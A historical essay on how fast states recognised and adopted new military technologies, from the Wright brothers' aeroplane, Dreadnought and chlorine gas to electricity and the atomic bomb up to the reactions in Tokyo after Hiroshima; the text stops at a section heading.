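Orville and Wilbur Wright made the first controlled, powered aeroplane flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903. The longest lasted 59 seconds. Few newspapers reported the flights, and the early accounts were badly garbled. The timing was also unlucky, because nine days earlier a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had crashed into the Potomac for the second time in two months. The US Army had put $50,000 into the machine, and the press and Congress criticised the project harshly.

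The Wright brothers spent 1904 and 1905 improving their machine in a pasture outside Dayton, Ohio. In May 1904 they invited reporters, but the engine gave trouble, the machine barely left the ground, and the reporters lost interest. The first published eyewitness account of a full circle in the air appeared in January 1905 in a magazine for beekeepers, whose publisher had happened to visit. On 5 October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles in 39 minutes.

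In January 1905 the Wrights offered the War Department a machine through their congressman. The Army board that dealt with inventions answered that it could not pay to develop experimental aircraft, which they had not asked it to do. They tried again that October, and the board said it would take no further action until someone produced a machine that had been shown to fly level and carry an operator. The Wrights had one, but they would not fly it for a buyer who had not signed a contract. They did not receive their patent until May 1906, and they feared that anyone who saw the machine could copy it. The Army would not sign without seeing it, and the brothers did not fly at all between October 1905 and May 1908.

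The press was suspicious of this silence. In January 1906 *Scientific American* doubted that such flights could have escaped American reporters, and in February the Paris edition of the *New York Herald* asked whether the brothers were "fliers or liars". *Scientific American* then wrote to people whom the Wrights had named as witnesses, a simple check that any government could also have made. It accepted the claims by the end of the year.

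The US Army also changed its position before it had seen a flight. It invited bids for an aeroplane in December 1907 and signed a $25,000 contract with the Wrights in February 1908, on condition that the machine passed its trials. The public flights of 1908 therefore explain the change in public opinion but not the Army's decision. On 8 August Wilbur flew for less than two minutes at a racecourse near Le Mans, banking smoothly through his turns. French aviators in the crowd knew how hard turning was and conceded almost at once that he was far ahead of them. Ernest Archdeacon, a patron of French aviation who had publicly doubted the brothers, admitted that he had been wrong. In September Orville flew for over an hour at Fort Myer, outside Washington.

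These dates limit how much delay secrecy can have caused. Almost 56 months passed between the first flight and Le Mans. For the first 22, the Wrights were still turning a machine capable of short hops into a useful one, so an observer in 1904 might reasonably have been unimpressed. Secrecy can therefore have delayed public recognition by at most the other 34 months, from October 1905. It can have delayed the Army by at most 26 months, up to its invitation for bids. The actual delay due to secrecy was probably somewhat shorter, since a sceptical board might have taken some time to act even after a public flight in 1905.

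Before October 1905 the Wrights flew in an open field beside a trolley line, where dozens of local people saw them, so "secrecy" is also too strong a word for how they behaved. They lacked witnesses whom other people would believe, and the flying at Le Mans gave them such witnesses within minutes.

Adaptation took longer, at least in the United States. The Army accepted its first aeroplane in August 1909 and did not get a second until 1911, when Congress first voted money specifically for military aviation.

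### HMS *Dreadnought* and the German reply

Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in February 1906 and brought her into service that December. She had ten heavy guns where earlier battleships had four, and a speed of 21 knots against their 18 (Ross, *Dreadnought*, 2004). The idea was already public. The Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti had published a proposal for such a ship in 1903, and by the middle of 1905 Congress had authorised two American ships with only heavy guns.

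Germany had been building up its fleet to challenge Britain since 1898, and it immediately understood the importance of *Dreadnought*. The Reichstag voted money for larger battleships in the spring of 1906. The first German dreadnought, *Nassau*, was laid down in July 1907, 17 months after the British launch, and entered service in October 1909. The new ships were too big for the Kiel Canal, which let the German fleet move between the Baltic and the North Sea, and Germany did not finish enlarging the canal until June 1914. By that measure, Germany took more than eight years to adapt fully, but it spent almost none of that time working out why the ship mattered.

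*Dreadnought* had this effect without fighting anyone. Designers already knew the arguments for heavy guns, but the finished ship proved that the largest navy in the world had committed itself to the type. Sandhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that the new battleship made all earlier battleships obsolete, including Britain's many, which gave Germany a chance to catch up.

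Britain spent heavily to prevent that. *Weapons and Warfare*, a military history website, reports that by mid-1910 Britain led by 22 to 13 in the new battleships and their faster variant, the battlecruisers.

### Chlorine at Ypres and Loos

On the afternoon of 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened nearly 6,000 cylinders and let about 150 tons of chlorine drift over French and Algerian soldiers. The soldiers had no protection, and those who could run did, leaving a gap several kilometres wide in the line.

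About a week before the attack, a German deserter described the gas cylinders to the French and showed them the crude mask he had been given. Allied commanders circulated the report but mostly disbelieved it, and they did very little until the attack removed all doubt. Before then they knew of the weapon only as a claim, much as readers of the beekeeping magazine knew of the aeroplane.

The German high command had not fully believed in the gas either. It treated the attack as a trial and kept few reserves ready, so the Germans could not exploit the gap before Canadian and British troops filled it. The British were similarly surprised by the success of their own tanks at Cambrai two years later.

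Within days, British soldiers were protecting themselves by tying wet cloths over their mouths during attacks, and by early July the whole British force in France had chemically treated hoods. Retaliation took longer. The day after the first attack, Sir John French, the British commander, asked London for gas weapons, but the army had to form special gas companies and find enough liquid chlorine, which only one British firm could make in quantity. The army released its own gas at Loos on 25 September 1915, 156 days after Ypres. In places the wind was too weak or blew the wrong way, and the gas injured more than 2,000 British soldiers, though it killed very few of them.

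Germany first fired mustard gas shells in July 1917, by which time the British army had learned a great deal about chemical weapons since 1915. But mustard gas was much harder to manufacture than chlorine, and Britain did not fire its own until September 1918. This lag of some 14 months was nearly three times as long as the lag for chlorine.

### Adoption-capacity theory

If manufacturing can matter more than understanding, the time between a demonstration and its imitation needs an explanation of its own. The four cases vary a good deal:

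| Technology | Convincing demonstration | First service with a follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine gas | Ypres, April 1915 | British attack at Loos, September 1915 | 5 months |
| Aeroplane | Le Mans, August 1908 | US Army accepts one, August 1909 | 12 months |
| Dreadnought | *Dreadnought* in service, December 1906 | *Nassau* in service, October 1909 | 2 years 10 months |
| Ironclad | Kinburn, October 1855 | *Warrior* in service, August 1861 | 5 years 9 months |

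Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory to explain differences of this kind. The theory covers major changes in how leading armed forces fight, and measures time from what he calls the demonstration point. Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* describes this as the moment when a pioneer's action makes an innovation's full potential reasonably well known to other states. A state can then copy the innovation, look for a way to counter it, ally with a state that has it, or stay neutral.

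According to the theory, two things govern how fast an innovation spreads. One is its financial intensity, which depends mainly on the price of each unit. This is lower when the technology has civilian uses, because commercial buyers then pay for part of the development. The other is the organisational capital it requires, or a force's ability to change its doctrine, education and training. Horowitz can't observe this directly, so he estimates it from how broadly a force defines its task, how much it spends on experiments, and how long it has gone without a change of regime or a major defeat. He expects old organisations with narrowly defined tasks to struggle most.

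Innovations spread more slowly the more money or organisational change they require, but the two requirements favour different states. Expensive innovations favour states that are already rich, so they tend to preserve the existing ranking of powers. A rich state can fail to adopt a disruptive innovation if its officers have built their careers on the old way of fighting, and whoever masters it first gains a longer lead. The aircraft carrier was both expensive and disruptive. The Royal Navy invented it but, as Horowitz recounts, saw aircraft mainly as spotters for its battleships' guns. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and realised that a carrier could strike on its own. The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy carrier warfare and failed. Horowitz rates the atomic bomb, by contrast, as very expensive but organisationally easy to adopt.

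He rates battleships as medium on both counts, and the dreadnought fits his theory fairly well. It cost a great deal, but a navy that already ran battleships could operate it without rethinking the navy's purpose. As the theory implies, wealthy naval powers copied it within a few years. Horowitz adds that the size of the advance helped newer naval powers such as Germany, which did not have a large, outdated fleet to remake or abandon. Britain's lead in 1910 fits the other half of the theory, since a contest decided mostly by money should favour the richer navy.

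Gas also fits the theory, because chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical and releasing it needed only a few specialist companies. The theory explains the aeroplane less well. Any large state could afford several at $25,000 each, yet the United States, the richest country in the world, had only one for nearly two years. The simplest explanation is that it faced no serious threat from its neighbours and was in little hurry. Britain's slowness over ironclads was also largely a choice. The theory also doesn't cover the years before a demonstration, when most of the Wrights' delay occurred.

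Horowitz uses the French navy as a puzzle. As Larsen (2018) relays it in *Power and Arms*, France was first with a string of naval inventions between 1850 and 1880, including the ironclad, but gained no lasting advantage from them. Her explanation is that French officers disagreed about strategy and never fitted the new ships into a settled way of fighting. Breemer's account of the 1850s fits the theory less well, because it suggests that France did have a plan for its ironclads, but Britain copied them quickly and could build more.

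Other critics object that the theory neglects how much a state wants a weapon. The Yale Review essay cites North Korea, which acquired nuclear weapons despite being very poor. It also says the organisational half of the theory may be circular. If organisational capital is vaguely defined, an analyst can always infer from a state's success that it had enough.

### The argument over suicide bombing

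*Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, by Horowitz, tests adoption-capacity theory outside naval warfare, on suicide bombing. The tactic costs little money but disrupts an organisation, because a group has to recruit and train people in new ways and loses them with each attack. If organisation matters, long-established groups should avoid the tactic and young ones should adopt it. Horowitz found this pattern across 233 terrorist groups. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted suicide bombing, while al-Qaeda, which had few established methods to unlearn, sent men to study how Hezbollah did it.

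The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli re-examined the data in *The spread of military innovations* and concluded that the case does not support the theory. They answered Horowitz's reply in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (Gilli and Gilli, 2015). Their main complaint is that he measured a group's age by counting the years from its founding to 2006, whether or not it still existed, so a group that was founded in 1983 and collapsed within a year counts as 23 years old. In effect, this measures when a group began. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 were founded after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they may have formed in order to carry out such bombings. The Gillis also argue that size would be a better guide to rigidity than age.

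The Gillis also object that Horowitz assumed every group had a similar interest in the tactic, and so treated each group that did not adopt it as unable to. They reasoned that ordinary attacks fail against a well-protected enemy, so they added a measure of incentive, the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army a group was fighting. With that included, the effect of age was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models.

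Horowitz replied, as they quote him, that founding date is the right measure because it indicates whether a group had settled habits before suicide bombing appeared in the early 1980s. He called size irrelevant to his theory and reran the analysis with a different measure of age and without groups that had ended before 1987. He also criticised their use of armoured vehicles, because suicide bombers usually hit fixed targets such as police stations, not tanks.

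That last point is a good one, and the Gillis concede that their measure is imperfect. But they argue that Horowitz never dealt with the problem of incentives, and that his defence of founding dates creates a new difficulty. A group founded in 1990 had seen many more suicide attacks than one that disbanded in 1985, so it may have been imitating what it saw rather than showing any special flexibility. The dispute weakens one statistical test more than it weakens the theory. The Gillis also think that organisation affects how military innovations spread, and have argued this about drones. Still, the slow start of American military aviation raises the same problem of incentives, because a state that does not adopt a weapon may lack the capacity or may just not want it very much.

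### Electricity, which had no Kitty Hawk

Ironclads, aeroplanes, dreadnoughts and gas each had a date on which an outsider could see what had changed. Electricity had no such date, though it changed armed forces at least as much over the same decades. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) explain this by classing electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, finds uses almost everywhere, and needs changes in other equipment before it has its full effect. They argue that its military effects are therefore broad and late, and that some come indirectly, through a more productive economy.

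People expected electricity to transform war but were wrong about how. In 1889 one publication predicted engines that would deliver electric shocks on the battlefield. In 1896 another predicted destructive rays, and as late as 1911 *Technical World* magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores and make guns obsolete. Armed forces instead got searchlights, electrically fired guns, telephones and wireless. An American ordnance engineer admitted in 1892 that nobody in the Civil War had an imagination "sufficiently elastic" to foresee how far electricity would reach.

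Some of these uses were part of weapons that became famous under other names. A dreadnought's advantage was its ability to hit at long range, which depended on electrical range-finders and on communications that let one position direct all the guns. An observer on shore in 1906 could count the guns but could not see the wiring these systems used.

Armed forces were slow to adopt electrical technology even when it was available. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers thought that orders by wireless would undermine their authority aboard their own ships. Money was also a problem. Before the First World War, the US Army paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The Army had also wired its coastal forts for direct current while industry was moving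 to alternating current, and it eventually had to switch because separate systems cost too much. The two electrical innovations that Ding and Dafoe traced became standard in the leading armed forces only just before 1914, nearly half a century after the practical dynamo appeared in 1866. Radar did not enter service until the late 1930s, and during the Second World War electrified factories produced weapons on a scale that earlier industry could not have managed.

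Countries with strong civilian industries also benefited more from electricity. Russia pioneered the jamming of enemy radio in 1904, and its army sponsored research and trained scientists. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and relied on foreign suppliers for important parts. At Tannenberg in August 1914, its armies communicated so badly, and encrypted so little, that the Germans learned their marching orders. The Germans took about 100,000 prisoners in the battle.

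Ding and Dafoe use submarines to check whether Russia was backward in everything. A submarine is a single weapon that needs a fairly small group of skilled people, and Russia came closer to Britain in this area. In the Baltic its *Bars*-class boats sank eight merchant ships in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines sank 15 in all. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because these submarines ran on electric motors under water and so were themselves a product of the electrical industry that Russia supposedly lacked. Russia could evidently obtain enough electrical equipment for a few dozen boats but had difficulty supplying a whole army.

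## Nuclear fission before Hiroshima, 1938 to 1945

People generally knew that guns, ironclads and aeroplanes worked before they grasped what these devices could do. The atomic bomb reversed this order. By March 1940, two physicists in Birmingham had described the blast, the fallout and the case for deterrence, more than five years before anyone knew that such a bomb would work. Other insiders and the governments they advised took very different lengths of time to reach the same view, although they had mostly read the same published papers.

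### From Szilard's idea to the neutron counts

Scientists had known since the early 1900s that atoms contain an enormous amount of energy, but nobody knew how to release it. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called hopes of using it "moonshine". This was a reasonable view, because physicists could break up light nuclei by firing particles at them, but so few particles hit that the experiments used far more energy than they released.

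Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that year and settled in London, was bothered by Rutherford's remark and looked for a way round the problem. He realised that neutrons might provide one if some element gave off two of them each time it absorbed one. Each reaction could then cause two more, in what is called a chain reaction. After eighty doublings, a single neutron would have led to about 10²⁴ reactions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

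Szilard had read *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy cities. He took the danger seriously enough to patent the chain reaction and assign the patent to the British Admiralty, which would keep it secret. But he did not know which element to use. According to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of reactions to the discovery, British physicists showed no enthusiasm for searching for it. His candidates, beryllium and indium, were wrong, and in the last days of 1938 he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

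That same month, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had found the effect he needed when they hit uranium with neutrons and detected much lighter elements among the products. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus was splitting into two large pieces, a process they called fission. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome had split uranium in 1934 but thought they were making heavier elements. Leading nuclear physicists therefore took four years to recognise that their own experiments were producing fission. In late January 1939 Szilard cabled London to disregard his letter about the patent.

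Once physicists knew about fission, many of them quickly saw its implications. In Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first argued on theoretical grounds that fission was impossible. A few hours later, a colleague showed him the electrical pulses from splitting uranium. Within minutes he suggested that fission should also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that Oppenheimer, Fermi and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of one in the previous six years.

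Around 1 February, Szilard proposed that physicists stop publishing work on fission, so as not to help Germany. Fermi, who had by then moved to New York, replied "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was too unlikely to justify such a break with scientific openness. His view was defensible, since nobody had yet shown that fission released any neutrons. Szilard had no proof either, but he thought the possibility of a bomb was reason enough to keep quiet.

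Experiments in New York and Paris that spring showed that fission releases neutrons, an estimated 2 to 3.5 each time (the correct figure is about 2.5). A chain reaction requires each fission to cause at least one more on average, so this estimate left a reasonable margin for neutrons that escape from the uranium or are absorbed without splitting anything. Fermi changed his mind in March and agreed to hold back his results. Joliot-Curie's team refused and published in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April.

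### The spring of 1939 in the newspapers

The second French paper, which gave the figure of 3.5 neutrons, affected governments within days. On 24 April two Hamburg chemists wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. On 26 April a British minister asked colleagues to secure as much Belgian uranium as they could. On 29 April the German education ministry held a conference on fission, and officials decided to collect all the uranium in the country.

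On the day of the German conference, American physicists publicly debated the same subject at a meeting in Washington. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr told them that pure uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, could in theory explode with enough force to destroy everything for miles around. The New York Times ran the story under the headline "Vision Earth Rocked by Isotope Blast". Ord dates the article to 29 April, but Plokhy, in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, dates it to 30 April, the day after the meeting. The later date is more likely because the article reported what the speakers said.

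*Science News Letter*, an American magazine for general readers, had connected fission with explosives even earlier, on 11 February, but only to tell readers not to worry. Badash and his co-authors conclude that any literate person in 1939 could have known that atomic bombs were conceivable. But readers had little way of telling sound claims from silly ones. In May, for example, the *New York Times* science writer William Laurence wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole a hundred miles wide.

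Most physicists thought a bomb was a long way off. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. The two are chemically identical, so separating them is extremely laborious. Bohr said in April that making a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country. Fermi briefed the US Navy in March, but it was more interested in using fission to power submarines, and offered $1,500 for research.

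### The Einstein-Szilard letter

Szilard's next attempt to warn the American government was a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, which he drafted and Albert Einstein signed. The letter said that a chain reaction in uranium might produce power, radioactive materials and an extremely powerful bomb. It added that a single bomb carried by ship might destroy a whole port, but might well be too heavy for an aircraft. Szilard and Einstein asked Roosevelt only to consider appointing someone to keep the government informed and help researchers obtain uranium and private funding.

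The economist Alexander Sachs delivered the letter on 11 October, after war had broken out in Europe. Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. In early 1940 the military provided $6,000, mainly for graphite. Roosevelt had learned from the letter that a bomb might be possible, but not how much uranium it would need or whether anyone could build one during the war.

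Britain was also slow to take the possibility of a bomb seriously. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, doubted that anyone could make one, and Winston Churchill passed on similar advice from the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann. By early 1940 British uranium research was in danger of stopping.

### The Frisch-Peierls memorandum

A chain reaction cannot grow in a lump of uranium below a certain size, the critical mass, because too many neutrons escape through the surface. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie, published an estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons if another material around the uranium reflected escaping neutrons back in. If these figures were right, a bomb would need so much uranium that it was hardly practical.

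Around February 1940, Frisch, by then in Birmingham, asked his colleague Rudolf Peierls how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. Peierls had already published a formula for the critical mass but had not put numbers into it. The two men estimated that about 600 grams would be enough. They set out their case in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, a short summary for officials with a technical appendix.

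The appendix first explains why a bomb could not use slow neutrons, which most researchers were working with because they split uranium-235 more readily. In a growing chain reaction, the number of neutrons after a time t is proportional to

e^(t/τ)

where τ is the time it takes the number to multiply by e, or about 2.7. Nearly all the energy comes in the last few multiples of τ. With slow neutrons, τ is at least a ten-thousandth of a second. Frisch and Peierls calculated that hot uranium would expand enough in that time to let the neutrons out and stop the reaction. The result would be an explosion no more powerful than an ordinary one. With fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235, τ falls to about four billionths of a second, some 25,000 times shorter. A large part of the energy would then come out before the bomb flew apart.

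Frisch and Peierls also showed how they arrived at 600 grams. They assumed that a fast neutron would travel an average of 2.6 centimetres through the metal before hitting a nucleus, and that almost every hit would cause fission. The critical radius came to 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 39 cubic centimetres and, at their assumed density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, weighs just under 600 grams. They estimated that a five-kilogram bomb would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite.

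Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was more than seventy times too small. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms and explains that the two physicists had overestimated how readily fast neutrons cause fission. Their radius was only about four times too small, but mass increases with the cube of the radius. In a longer analysis, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), Reed nevertheless judges their reasoning fundamentally sound.

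Frisch and Peierls greatly underestimated the critical mass, but the decision depended on whether a bomb needed kilograms or tons. They thought that a plant with 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, their estimate of 600 grams would take six days, the true figure of 46 kilograms about fifteen months, and ten tons more than 270 years. Their separation method was also unsuitable, but their memorandum gave officials a specific programme to examine, including experiments that could show fairly soon whether it was mistaken.

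The Einstein-Szilard letter gave Roosevelt a reason to worry. The Frisch-Peierls memorandum also answered the main objection that British advisers had raised, and its summary was short enough for officials to read. Mark Oliphant, the head of physics at Birmingham, sent it to Tizard, who had George Thomson of Imperial College convene a committee of physicists, code-named MAUD, to check it. The comparison with the letter is not entirely fair, because Frisch and Peierls also warned about Germany and were writing to a government already at war with it.

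A similar estimate had no effect in the Soviet Union. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, the historian David Holloway says that two physicists there, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used Peierls's published formula to calculate a critical mass of ten kilograms. Their paper was still unpublished when Germany invaded in June 1941, and their work on the subject stopped.

### The MAUD report in Washington

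The MAUD committee reported in July 1941 that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb, that aircraft could carry it, and that it could be ready in roughly two years. Its estimate of the uranium needed was much closer to the truth than the memorandum's. The Hiroshima bomb contained five or six times the committee's figure, though Ord notes that it would have worked with less. The committee expected a plant making ten bombs a year to cost $20 million, but the American uranium plants eventually cost more than forty times that. The underestimate probably helped the project, since a government in 1941 might well have refused to pay the real cost.

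Britain decided to go ahead in the late summer of 1941. The Americans had copies of the British work but seemed to be doing nothing with it, so Oliphant went to Washington in late August to find out why. In the Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, he recalls finding that Briggs had put the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant told American physicists about the results himself and won over Ernest Lawrence, an influential Berkeley physicist, who joined him in pressing for a larger effort.

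The story of Briggs's safe is true but incomplete. According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research organisation, had received a draft from London in July, and he briefed Roosevelt in October. Briggs therefore kept the findings from the scientists who could have acted on them, but not from Bush. The Department of Energy gives much of the credit to the British scientists' high standing in Washington, while Ord emphasises Oliphant and Lawrence, and both probably mattered.

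American researchers had lost time. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the project, nearly all the chain-reaction work in June 1940 was at Columbia University, where physicists were trying to sustain a reaction with slow neutrons. Szilard had mentioned a fast-neutron bomb in a March 1939 letter, but he expected it to be too heavy for an aircraft. Ord finds that the American programme did not consider fast neutrons in uranium-235 for two years, until the British explained the idea.

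The change is clearest in the spending. Ord counts $15 million spent in the three years of minor commitment up to September 1942. That month the army put General Leslie Groves in charge and the project received the highest priority. The next three years cost about $1.8 billion, more than a hundred times as much. At its peak the project employed over 125,000 people, nearly one in a thousand Americans.

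This ratio understates how much the government understood before 1942. About two-thirds of the money went on construction and about 8 per cent on research of all kinds, so even a well-run programme would have cost little in its early years. Fermi's team did not achieve the first controlled chain reaction until 2 December 1942, three months after the big spending began. A better committee could still have reached the point of building factories sooner, without needing much more money.

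### Five governments with the same physics

The five major powers that tried to develop a bomb started from the same published research and made their early decisions close together in time.

| Country | First official step | Main wartime decision |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | April 1939: ministry conference | 1942: no full-scale programme |
| Britain | April 1939: attempt to secure uranium | Late summer 1941: build a bomb |
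| United States | October 1939: Briggs committee | September 1942: full-scale programme |
| Soviet Union | July 1940: uranium commission | September 1942: small project to test feasibility |
| Japan | October 1940: army report | April 1941: feasibility study |

Germany was the first country to put its army in charge of fission research. The ordnance office took over in September 1939 and released physicists from military service to work on it. Ord rates the German and British commitments of 1939 and 1940 as moderate, when the US government was doing very little. Yet the evidence suggests that the Germans never considered a fast-neutron bomb. According to Plokhy, their best-known physicist, Werner Heisenberg, estimated in December 1939 that a bomb would need hundreds of tons of nearly pure uranium-235.

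In 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Heisenberg how much money he needed. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the physicists were not serious. Historians still disagree about why he asked for so little. Some think he knew how to make a bomb and hid what he knew, others that he got the physics wrong. Holloway describes a middle position, that he never tried very hard to find out. Germany had the means to pursue a bomb, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb.

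Japan had excellent equipment, including two cyclotrons, particle accelerators that German physicists envied. But its physicists were in no hurry to lobby the government, and its officials did not fear an enemy bomb. The army took an interest only because General Takeo Yasuda happened to share a train journey with the physicist Yoshio Nishina in the summer of 1940. In October, Yasuda's staff reported that Japan had enough uranium, but he did not ask for a feasibility study until April 1941. Ord counts about 100 researchers in the programme that followed.

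In the Soviet Union, two young physicists in Kharkiv proposed a uranium bomb to the defence ministry in October 1940, and experts rejected it twice. In the Wilson Center's *Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences* (1941), a reviewer treated practical use of the atom's energy as a fairly distant aim. Bohr held much the same opinion, so the failure was not uniquely Soviet. After the German invasion, the government had more urgent concerns than a weapon that was years away.

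### What secrecy did to recognition

Szilard had wanted secrecy since February 1939, but American physicists did not effectively stop publishing until mid-1940. Before then, open reporting had helped rivals. On 5 May 1940 Laurence published a front-page article in the New York Times about uranium-235 and German research. A Russian historian at Yale sent it to his father, the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, whose appeals led to the Soviet uranium commission that July.

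The halt in publication also helped rivals. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, looked through recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. Ord writes that the Soviets drew a similar inference in 1940 from the missing names of prominent scientists. For Flyorov, 1942 is the better date because he wrote that year to the physicist Igor Kurchatov, and then to Stalin, to urge a Soviet programme.

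Flyorov's reasoning was excellent, but it may not have changed Soviet policy. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* leaves open whether Stalin saw the letter. Stalin approved a small project on 28 September 1942, but Holloway links this to intelligence about German work and to a directive that the physicist Abram Ioffe drafted.

Soviet spies obtained the substance of the MAUD report in the autumn of 1941, around the time American scientists were learning of it. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap because the material seemed too good. Kurchatov first saw it about a year later and reported that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. In both Washington and Moscow, the report influenced scientists only after they were allowed to read it. Even then, Soviet leaders gave the work limited support, and in September 1944 Kurchatov was still asking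 Beria for more, according to the Wilson Center.

Secrecy protected some technical findings. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his measurements showing that graphite was good at slowing neutrons. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Soviet physicists published accurate measurements for graphite in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Ord argues that one of the most valuable secrets was that a bomb was feasible, because governments were reluctant to spend vast sums on something that might not work.

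American legislators knew less about the project than Soviet intelligence did. Congress funded it, but most members did not know what the money was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Roosevelt had confined nuclear policy to a small group in 1941, and Bush told the scientists not to discuss policy. Ord considers this a serious mistake, because the scientists had thought harder about the consequences than the politicians had. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb before giving Japan clear surrender terms and a chance to accept them, but the petition never reached him.

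Newspapers reported in 1939 and 1940 that uranium might destroy a city, but secrecy then kept almost all further news from the public for five years. On 16 July 1945, scientists including Frisch and Peierls watched the first test in the New Mexico desert and saw that the bomb worked. The army told local newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded.

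## Reactions to Hiroshima in 1945

The uranium bomb exploded over Hiroshima at 8.15 on the morning of 6 August 1945 and killed at least 70,000 people at once. Most people outside the city first heard what had exploded from a White House statement released nearly sixteen hours later, at midnight in Tokyo and late afternoon in England. In it, President Truman announced that one aircraft had dropped one bomb, more powerful than 20,000 tons of TNT (later estimates put it nearer 15,000). People who could not see the destruction for themselves had to decide whether to believe a government at war, which had good reason to exaggerate.

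### Tokyo before the Soviet attack

The first reports to reach Tokyo came from towns near Hiroshima. According to *What Happened*, an account of the bombing, people told navy headquarters about a "sinister cloud" and a "terrible flash". Officers were more puzzled than alarmed. Most thought American work on an atomic bomb was still at the research stage. Truman's statement gave them their first clear explanation.

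The Japanese cabinet met on the afternoon of 7 August. *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* (Hasegawa, 2007) reconstructs the meeting from memoirs and post-war interrogations. Most ministers already knew that the bomb was probably atomic, but the army minister, Korechika Anami, dismissed the American statement as propaganda. The cabinet agreed to wait for investigators to report from Hiroshima. It also decided to protest through Switzerland and the Red Cross that the bomb violated the international ban on poison gas.

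Torashiro Kawabe, the army's deputy chief of staff, wrote in his diary that day that the reports had seriously disturbed him, but that Japan must fight on. In 1949 he recalled that most army officers had not realised at first that the bomb was atomic, and had little idea how terrible such a weapon was. They learned of the destruction only gradually. Tokyo was too far away to be damaged by the bomb, and its people were used to air raids.

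Yoshio Nishina, the physicist who led the army's small atomic project, went to Hiroshima to inspect the damage. His report that the bomb was atomic reached the prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, on the evening of 8 August. Suzuki immediately ordered meetings for the next day to discuss ending the war. The Japanese government took about two and a half days to recognise the bomb as atomic, counting from the explosion to confirmation by its own expert.

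The Japanese public knew much less. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Coverage of the Atomic Bombing*, officials spoke of a "new type of bomb", told people to strengthen their air-raid shelters, and tightly controlled the press to hide the scale of the damage.

### Guessing the size of the American arsenal

Once Japanese officials accepted that the bomb was atomic, they argued about how many more the Americans had. Kawabe, who knew something about the subject, thought that even the United States could not make many. Admiral Soemu Toyoda, the navy's chief of staff, also doubted that the Americans could drop them often, because radioactive material was scarce and people around the world would object. After the second bomb, Anami told colleagues that the Americans might have more than a hundred and that Tokyo might be next. His figure apparently came from Marcus McDilda, a captured American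 fighter pilot who knew nothing about the project and made up the number under interrogation.

The Americans had no third bomb ready. According to Hasegawa, the earliest one could have been ready was some time after 19 August, and seven were due before 1 November, or roughly one every week and a half. Kawabe and Toyoda had guessed much better than Anami. Anami's figure should have been terrifying, but it changed nobody's position, and Anami himself still wanted to fight.

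The Japanese army planned to inflict such heavy losses on an American landing that the United States would offer better terms. Its planners explained in September 1945 that they had expected atomic bombs to be very hard to use on a battlefield, where the two sides would be close together. Suzuki, by contrast, had concluded that a country with such a weapon no longer needed to land at all, as he told American interrogators that December. He understood the bomb better than the army's planners did, although American planners were still preparing to invade in August 1945.

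### The decisions of 9 to 15 August

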